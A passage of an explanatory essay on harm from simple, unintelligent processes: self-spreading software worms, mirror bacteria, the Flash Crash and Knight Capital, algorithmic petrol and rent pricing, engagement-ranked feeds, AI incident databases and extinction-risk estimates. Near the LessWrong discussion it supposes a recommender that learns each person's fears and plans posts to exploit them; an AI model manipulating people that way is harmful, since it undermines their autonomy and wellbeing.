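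On 4 August 2026, a related worm called ChainDrop spread from one programmer's account. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that it got into more than 430 packages. The two billion installs measure those packages' popularity, not the number of computers infected. Attackers had to break into the first account themselves, but Trent (2026) points out in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such a worm then runs without them.

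The version that Akamai studied in May also leaves a small program running in the background, which wipes the owner's files if the owner cancels the stolen credential. This looks like retaliation and makes cleaning up harder, but it is a fixed rule that works only if the worm's designers guessed correctly what the owner would do first. Defenders who know about the program can remove it before they cancel anything, and the worm will not adjust. Its designers can release a new version, so the opponent that defenders face over time is the group of people behind the worm.

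### Mirror bacteria

People would have to design the first mirror bacterium, as they did Slammer, but it could then spread and evolve by natural selection, as the plague bacterium did. No mirror bacteria exist today. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had previously hoped to make mirror bacteria, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make them.

Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. A cell with only some of them reversed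 wouldn't work, so evolving a mirror bacterium is an extreme case of a long path whose early steps bring no reward.

Mirror bacteria are a concern because the usual limits on bacteria depend on molecules fitting together. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise them partly by shape, so both might miss mirror bacteria. Most antibiotics would also fail. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water like an invasive species with no natural enemies. New drugs might protect some people, but the WHO doubts that anyone could protect every affected species. Mirror bacteria would have so many possible hosts that wiping out one host species wouldn't stop them, as has happened on a smaller scale with the amphibian fungus. They are the closest real proposal to the kind of grey goo that needs no ability to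 make decisions.

The main doubt is whether mirror bacteria could find enough to eat. Many nutrients also have a handedness, and mirror bacteria could use only some of them. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) modelled competition between natural bacteria and mirror versions, with and without predators. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports its conclusion that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. In these models, escaping predators helps mirror bacteria mainly where the natural ecosystem is already in poor condition or predators are unusually effective.

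Critics reply that such predators aren't unusual, and that viruses and grazing microbes often limit bacterial populations in surface waters and healthy soils.

The growth threshold helps explain the disagreement. Suppose natural bacteria double every day and enemies kill half of them, so their numbers stay level. A poorly fed mirror version that grew by 30% a day and lost 10% would increase about a hundredfold in a month. If it grew by only 5% a day, it would die out. Nobody has measured how fast mirror bacteria would grow or die, and competition for food in a lake is a poor guide to growth inside a body, where there may be few rivals. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where one of the warning's lead authors works, concedes in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that the bacteria may not be a grave threat at all.

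The long survival of humans and other species is some reassurance about natural diseases, but not about a mirror organism, which evolution couldn't have made. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that some of the risks would be impossible to confirm without creating the organism. That is a strong argument for not creating it, since nobody expects to gain much by doing so. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules, including ingredients for medicines, without a living cell, and these molecules can't multiply.

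There is probably time to act. The WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and the JCVI estimates 10 to 30 years. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to agree on red lines, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium.

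The United States has gone furthest in practice. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous work that makes biological agents more harmful, explicitly including the creation of mirror organisms. Agencies have until January 2027 to publish detailed rules. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, but institutions that do it may later lose federal funding.

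There is no binding international ban on creating mirror bacteria. Scientists disagree about how early in the research a ban should start, because some of the techniques needed to make a mirror bacterium also produce useful molecules.

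## Trading, pricing and content-ranking software in use

Unlike water hyacinth, which takes over lakes against the wishes of the people who use them, simple software often gets its power from people. Its owners give it a trading account, control over prices or an audience of millions as soon as they switch it on, so it doesn't need the long series of unrewarded steps that keeps most blind processes from gaining power. Some of this software only follows a fixed rule and so isn't a blind optimiser, but it still shows how much harm a program without foresight can do once people have given it authority.

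### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), share indices had already lost more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes.

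The trigger was a large sale of E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to the official description reproduced in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used human traders as well as programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold 35,000 in 13 minutes.

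The rule normally keeps a sale small compared with the market, but it fails when heavy trading doesn't mean that there are many buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then tried to get rid of them, often by selling them to one another. In the most intense 14 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone called for the sale of about 2,400 more contracts. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that this effect sped up the sale and probably pushed the price down further.

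A simple model shows how the feedback works. Let *B* be the trading that would have happened anyway, and suppose that each contract the program sells leads other traders to exchange *m* more:

next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × this minute's volume

If *m* is 5, volume settles at about 2.2 times *B*. If *m* is above about 10, volume grows until something else stops it. Volume during the crash averaged nearly eight times its earlier level. The model would produce that increase with an *m* of about 9, although other sellers also contributed to the actual one.

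By 2:45:28 p.m., the number of E-Mini contracts that people were offering to buy had fallen below 1% of its level that morning. Another fixed rule, at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, then halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-Mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares fell for longer. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

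Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. On a calm day the same behaviour only speeds up small price changes. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including some on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

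No program involved was trying to crash the market or had to resist anyone. The market could handle ordinary selling but was vulnerable to a seller that sped up as trading became more frantic. Kirilenko and colleagues think such crashes probably do little lasting damage to how well markets work, so this one falls well short of serious harm.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The loss came from a fault rather than from optimisation.

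The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which split large orders into smaller ones. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted how many shares had been bought or sold, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was filled. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old switch. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so the switch still turned on Power Peg there.

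When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

People had several chances to prevent this. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but the company hadn't set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. A check that compared orders going into the router with orders coming out would also have caught the fault.

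The attempted repair made things worse. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The staff could plan, but they had misdiagnosed the problem, and the program was losing the company an average of $10 million a minute while they looked for the cause.

The fault could not spread beyond Knight's servers or continue once staff disconnected them. But a random change to a tuned system can be very expensive when the system can spend billions of dollars without human approval. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier errors, including a $7.5 million loss less than a year before.

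### Forced selling in 2025 and 2026

A larger episode began on 10 October 2025, when the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese imports. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency exchanges closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions within 24 hours. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* says the episode affected at least 1.6 million accounts and that people still dispute its main cause.

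These traders had used leverage, which magnifies gains and losses. With $1,000, a trader might hold a position worth $10,000, so a 10% fall would wipe out the stake. The exchange's software automatically closes the position as the price nears that point, so that the exchange isn't left with the loss. But each forced sale can push the price down further and trigger more forced sales.

This resembles an epidemic, and *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports the equivalent of the reproduction number, R, for Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade. Each dollar of forced selling led to at most about 20 cents more, far below the one dollar needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Forced sales on the open market totalled $644 million in the first half hour and only $733 million after nearly 16 hours. Most of the damage therefore came from the initial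 shock hitting a large stock of risky bets, rather than from sales setting off other sales.

Hyperliquid also had a backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market. In the worst minute, it absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in failing positions. Garcia Seuma expects stronger chain reactions on exchanges without such a fund. The measurements also leave out feedback between exchanges, which share the same prices.

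When such protections run out, many exchanges close the positions of traders on the winning side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) explains that most exchanges rank those traders by percentage profit multiplied by leverage and work down the list. Campbell and colleagues calculate that Hyperliquid could have reduced its risk of further losses by trimming the most leveraged accounts instead of closing accounts completely. Human judgement isn't always better in a crisis. When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled trades already made, which led to lawsuits and damaged confidence in the exchange.

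Price swings blamed on trading algorithms can have another cause. On 3 August 2026, India introduced a 20-minute auction to set closing share prices, and sharp swings followed. The head of the country's National Stock Exchange blamed trading algorithms (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). But Shetty and Modak, in *India's biggest stock market reform endures a rocky first week of trading*, attribute much of the trouble to fast trading firms staying away, which left so few orders that modest ones could move prices. Even on a day of record trading at the end of August, about 60 stocks hit their 3% price limits (Chakraborty and Shetty, *India's stock auction needs market makers as price swings persist*).

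### German petrol stations

A crash is easy to see, but the laboratory experiments with Q-learning suggest that pricing software could cost people money for years without anyone noticing. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for this effect in a real market, using prices from 16,027 German petrol stations between 2016 and 2018.

No public record shows which stations used pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from how stations set their prices. For each station, they found the weeks in which three things changed most abruptly: how often it changed its price daily, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the abrupt changes came in mid-2017, when the software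 became widely available in Germany.

Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could still mislead, because a station with a good manager might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. A brand's decision affects its stations' choices but shouldn't depend on how good one local manager is.

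| Stations | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| No competitor in the postcode | No significant change |
| At least one competitor in the postcode | Up 0.9 cents a litre |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre (38%) |

The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition. If it had raised them by predicting demand or costs better, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they didn't, and their highest prices even fell. A single adopter can't weaken competition, because its rival can still undercut it. In the version published in 2024, Assad and colleagues found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

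Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents. One cuts its price by a cent and sells 300 litres more, so it earns €11 more an hour. Once the other matches the cut, both sell 1,000 litres at 7 cents, and each earns €10 an hour less than at the start. If the other station's manager takes ten hours to match the cut, the first station gains €110 in that time. If software matches it in five minutes, the first station gains less than €1, so the cut isn't worth making.

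The German data fit this explanation. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. German law makes it easier to respond quickly because stations must report each new price within a minute. The law was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but software can also use the reports to track competitors' prices.

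Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as evidence that the programs were learning not to compete, as the simulated ones did. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because software companies reveal little about their methods. One supplier's published method uses a neural network to predict results from current conditions, so it has some foresight. But a simple rule of immediately matching every price cut could also discourage undercutting. For a driver buying 50 litres, the average price rise of 4 cents a litre comes to €2, a small loss that few people would connect to software.

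### Rent-setting software

Rent-setting software can weaken competition more directly, because one program may advise many competing landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which recommends rents for millions of American flats. The department said that RealPage's software used private data from landlords about their rents and vacancies to recommend prices to their competitors. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that such software added about $25 a month to the average affected rent. The White House's economic advisers put the figure at $70 in December 2024. The estimates differ partly because nobody can observe what landlords would have charged without the software.

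In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement. RealPage could keep selling its software, but any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It couldn't use competitors' private data to set current rents. It would also have to change features that made recommended rents slow to fall, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the department. In a separate case brought by renters, more than two dozen landlords had agreed by October 2025 to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest US apartment manager.

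In October 2025, New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. California also passed a broader law on shared pricing algorithms. RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software, sued New York the next month, arguing that the ban violated its right to free speech. A company that makes money from a program can hire lawyers to protect the program's place in a market, even if the program has no ability to do so itself.

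### How a feed chooses posts

Social media companies have given ranking software authority over what billions of people see. Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, so outsiders can follow how it worked. For each reader, the software first narrowed hundreds of millions of recent posts down to about 1,500. A neural network then predicted how likely the reader was to react to each one in various ways, and the software added up the predictions:

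score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.07, or about 0.12. An angry political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.41, or about 0.43. The angry post therefore ranks higher, although it is less than half as likely to get a like.

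Twitter did lower a post's score by 74 times the chance that a reader would ask to see less of such content. But the angry post would stay ahead of the photo unless that chance exceeded about four in a thousand, and most people who dislike a post just scroll past it.

Video services often rank videos by viewing time rather than replies. In 2016, Google engineers described how YouTube ranked videos by the viewing time it expected each time it showed one. An hour-long video that one person in ten would finish could therefore rank above a five-minute video that everyone would finish.

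Engineers also change the software through a slower process of trial and error. They test a change on some users, measure whether those users spend more time or click more, and keep the change if they do. This process could favour a design that makes people more irritable or forms a habit, even if no model predicted that effect and no engineer intended it.

### What audits and experiments have found

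*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured posts that readers wanted. The researchers collected posts from the feeds of 806 users in February 2023. Each user rated posts that Twitter's software had put at the top of their feed and the most recent posts from accounts they followed, without being told which were which.

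Of the political posts the software chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the most recent political posts. Readers said the chosen political posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the software's choices across all subjects, but not among political posts. Engagement is therefore a fairly good proxy for what people want to read in general, but a poor one for politics. Ranking posts by readers' stated preferences reduced the hostility but risked showing people more posts they already agreed with.

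That audit measured only what people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on attitudes in an experiment published in *Science*. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for ten days, moving posts hostile to political opponents or democratic principles either up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about two points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in the US population.

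In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in some of their views, including on the war in Ukraine and on criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their dislike of the other party didn't change significantly. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, apparently because people had started following conservative activists while it was on and kept following them afterwards.

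This asymmetry may help explain an earlier result that seemed to show that ranking software was not to blame. Around the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues gave chronological feeds to some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months, and found no significant change in polarisation. The chronological feeds also showed people more material from untrustworthy sources. But everyone in the study had already used a ranked feed, so the result doesn't show how polarised they would have been if they had never used one.

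Leaving altogether doesn't seem to make a large difference to most people's mood either. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the same election. Emotional state improved by an average of 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Some people may still be much better off without the service.

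These experiments also don't measure how ranking affects what people post, because changing a few thousand people's feeds doesn't change what everyone else posts. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published an internal Facebook report from 2019 in which a Polish political party said that a change to the ranking had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. Everyone who followed the party would have seen those posts, whichever feed they had.

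### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against ranking software concerns Myanmar, where soldiers began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya minority in August 2017. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. The mission also described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where most users treated Facebook as the internet.

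The mission criticised Facebook's response as slow and ineffective. It didn't measure how much of the violence was due to Facebook, but called for an independent study of that question. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's software actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya because such posts drew strong reactions. It cites an internal Facebook document about a video of a prominent anti-Rohingya monk, according to which over 70% of the video's views came from Facebook's automatic suggestions of what to watch next.

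This is good evidence that the software could spread such material widely, but it doesn't show how many people would have died without the software. Military officers ran fake accounts to stir up hatred, and the army planned and carried out most of the killing. Facebook had employed very few people who could read Burmese, so hateful posts often stayed up after users had reported them. The company accepted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. A simple optimiser therefore probably contributed to serious harm in Myanmar, but it didn't cause that harm alone.

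### Similar harms without a ranking algorithm

Hate can spread widely without ranking software. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a radio station whose staff chose what to broadcast urged its listeners to kill Tutsis. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of all participation in the violence.

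In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network whose users were language models with the traits of real American survey respondents. The users could post, repost and follow one another. The network had no software to predict what each user would react to, although it gave popular posts from strangers a better chance of being seen. Groups of like-minded users still formed, a small elite gained most of the followers, and extreme views received extra attention. The researchers tried six remedies, but none solved these problems. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme views more prominent.

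The simulation suggests that reposting can be enough. People repost what provokes them, and some of their followers repost it too, so provocative posts are copied more. This is selection among self-copiers, carried out by users. However, language models may exaggerate how partisan people are, and the simulation can't show how much worse a real network becomes when ranking software is added. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is better evidence on that point, because changing only the order of posts changed how real people felt.

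### Where the intelligence lies

If people write the posts and decide what to share, it isn't obvious that harm from a feed counts as harm without intelligence. A short exchange on the forum LessWrong gets to the centre of this. DialecticEel (2022), in *Misalignment Harms Can Be Caused by Low Intelligence Systems*, argues that the total effect of a company on a person is roughly the average strength of its influence multiplied by the time the person is exposed:

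size of effect ≈ average strength of influence × time

Neither quantity depends on how clever the software is. DialecticEel imagines a post so persuasive that everyone who reads it gives all their money to one company. The company's software could maximise profit just by showing people that post. Such a post may not exist, but the software rewards anyone who gets closer to writing it.

Another user, Dagon, objected that this leaves out the hard part, because finding or writing such a post would almost certainly take a complex model, and each reader might need a different post. Dagon made the same objection to DialecticEel's comparison with clinical trials, which test a drug with simple statistics but depend on years of clever work to invent it. DialecticEel replied that the last step can be simple and still determine the outcome. If one post worked on everybody, a bandit learner could find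 it, and people would have a reason to create it.

Both are partly right. A program can pick the most-clicked of a million posts just by counting. If the posts were random strings of letters, the winner would be harmless nonsense. The danger comes from the people who planned their posts, many of whom studied what had won before. The software selects from posts that people wrote with foresight, as the Polish party did when it changed what it wrote.

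The combination can therefore do things the program couldn't do alone, but the program still isn't harmless. Each writer wants only attention, votes or money. The program's ranking rule determines which of their efforts reach millions of people, and it can push all of them in a direction few would have chosen. With a better rule, the writers would apply the same intelligence to something else.

A third participant in the discussion warned against being too reassured by how simple today's software is. They said a recommender much smarter than its audience could work out each person's fears and plan a sequence of posts to exploit them. DialecticEel agreed that such a system could have more powerful effects, but argued that less intelligent systems could also cause severe harm.

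### Who holds the power

From 2017, Facebook's ranking software gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut this weight to zero in 2020, and that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material but used the service as much as before. The software did nothing to prevent the change, so by itself it doesn't have power over people.

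The company does have some power. Users can leave, but their friends and customers may stay, and nobody outside the company can edit the ranking. Competition also limits what the company can do. In the study by Guess and colleagues, people with chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, so a company that gave up ranking would probably lose advertising money to its rivals. A harmful rule can last for years because people profit from keeping it. Unlike a weed, it has defenders who can anticipate what regulators will do, lobby politicians and appeal against court decisions.

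Courts began to test that defence in 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman said that a childhood addiction to YouTube and Instagram had damaged her mental health. US law largely protects companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on design features such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded her $6 million. Both companies disputed the verdict. Meta argued that her problems had other causes, and it is hard to separate the effect of an app from everything else in a childhood.

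The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its services were for children. That case was mainly about sexual exploitation rather than addiction.

Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. At that rate, it takes about 11 minutes to bring in enough to cover its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles damages, and about 16 hours to cover the New Mexico penalty. Neither sum gives the company much reason to change a profitable design, but the Los Angeles trial was a test case for thousands of similar claims. European regulators can demand changes directly. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law, and said that the company might have to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and change how it recommends videos. If the Commission confirms the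 finding, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

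## Incident counts, extinction bounds and forecasts: where the harm concentrates

Researchers, courts and journalists picked out most of the cases so far because something had visibly gone wrong, so these cases can't show how common such harm is. Incident databases cover a wider range of cases. One is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Its examples include a driverless car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a flash crash, and a facial recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested.

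### What the databases contain

By the end of July 2026 the database had reached incident number 1,618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's larger monitor, which uses software to collect news in many languages, had listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm.

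These counts don't separate fixed rules, blind optimisers and planners, so we can't tell from them what share of the harm comes from simple systems. The nearest substitute is an MIT project that sorts the AI Incident Database by type of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives the project's figures for 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 38% of them, failures and limitations of AI systems for 21%, discrimination and toxic content for 16%, misinformation for 13%, and privacy and security for 7%. Only 24 incidents, under 2%, concern social, economic or environmental harm.

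About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. In one version of its *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents of malicious use were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A voice-cloning tool is narrow, because it does only one thing, but it is neither simple nor a blind optimiser. The swindler using it plans the crime, tries out different lies and keeps the ones that work. Narrow systems may therefore account for half or more of all recorded incidents, though software that is itself a blind optimiser could account for very few.

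Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved in incidents before 2023, and that deepfake videos have since overtaken all three. Reports of deepfakes grew faster, but the older systems did not necessarily become safer.

The newest entries show that incident counts do not measure the size of the harm. Of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, Atherton puts 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and 18 under vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Only five concern prices, jobs or profiling. One of these is an allegation that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices, starting in 2022. If the allegation is true, the higher prices affected a great many drivers, but the case counts as one incident, the same as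 a delivery robot crashing into a Chicago bus shelter.

### Why the counts mislead

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get into the database

If use of the software tripled and reporters became twice as likely to cover each case, the incident count would triple even though the software had become half as harmful per use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, but that share also depends on how much other AI news there is.

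Harm enters an incident database only if someone notices it, blames AI for it, records it and reports it, and the people running the database then find the report and accept it. If an event has a 90% chance of passing each of these six stages, it has a 53% chance of being included, but at 50% per stage that falls to about 1.6%. One type of harm could therefore appear in the database over thirty times as often as another that is equally common.

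Mengesha and colleagues expect incident reports to miss slow, diffuse harm most often. They describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, raises the same concern about subtle persuasion and dependence on software, which rarely produce a single event to report. One would expect software that maximises clicks or viewing time to cause these harms.

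How hard editors search also affects the counts. Fourteen of the 25 new entries on political influence concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some fake election videos there and searched back through the local news. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Incident counts can also be too high. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up article a month later can count as a new incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checked each OECD report for actual harm before including it in a study of 1,901 incidents. A single entry can also represent thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 involving conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Together, these entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 instances.

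The databases are good evidence that a type of harm occurs, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much of it there is. They also cover only AI, so they leave out the diseases that have killed far more people than any software.

### What human survival rules out

Humanity's own survival is a much longer record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant, μ, then:

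chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−μt)

Fossils show that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in 1.6 million |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% |

A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would make our survival extremely unlikely, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower. At a risk of 1 in 87,000, our survival would need only moderate luck, so the evidence against a risk that high is weaker. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also apply the formula to the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years old, and conclude that the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. That bound is less convincing for our own species, because the genus survived while Neanderthals and several other kinds of human died out.

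One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If it takes 200,000 years to develop science, every species that can date its own fossils will find a record at least that long, even if nearly all the others died out first. We could not then infer the risk of extinction from a long record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would usually have done so early. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, and that science depends on a chance event that takes a million years on average. Most species would die out before developing science, and those that did develop it would typically be about 1,000 years old, because hardly any would last longer. Humanity's record is 200 times as long, which is strong evidence that we don't live in such a world. In this model, allowing for survivorship raises the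 strictest limit only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, however slowly science tends to arise.

The reply fails if science can't arise early even by luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, long before these became widespread in Europe. But making art doesn't show that people could have learned to date fossils, and no group is known to have developed modern science early. Their comparison with other species is more persuasive, because our ability to do science doesn't depend on how long most other mammal species survive. A high estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000, which is well within the first two limits.

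This is the best available evidence on whether blind optimisation in nature can drive humans extinct. Natural selection has been producing new diseases throughout those 200,000 years, and none has done so. However, the bound does not apply to serious harm short of extinction, such as the Black Death and smallpox, which killed enormous numbers of people.

The bound also covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Our ancestors didn't face nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, mirror bacteria or AI, so we can't use 200,000 years of survival to bound these risks. The bound still helps a little with natural disease, even though aeroplanes can now carry an outbreak everywhere. Anyone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

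### What forecasters expect

New risks have no long record, so researchers have asked people to estimate them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

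The table combines the median forecasts for 2100 from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, from Hadshar, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
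| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Only the first row concerns a process with no designer. Superforecasters thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity, but less than a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. The experts' extinction estimates for the two kinds of pathogen differed a hundredfold. Both groups seem to have thought that foresight matters more for extinction than for mass death. This makes sense because *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in. Someone might design a pathogen to reach all of those environments, whereas no one directs the spread of a natural one.

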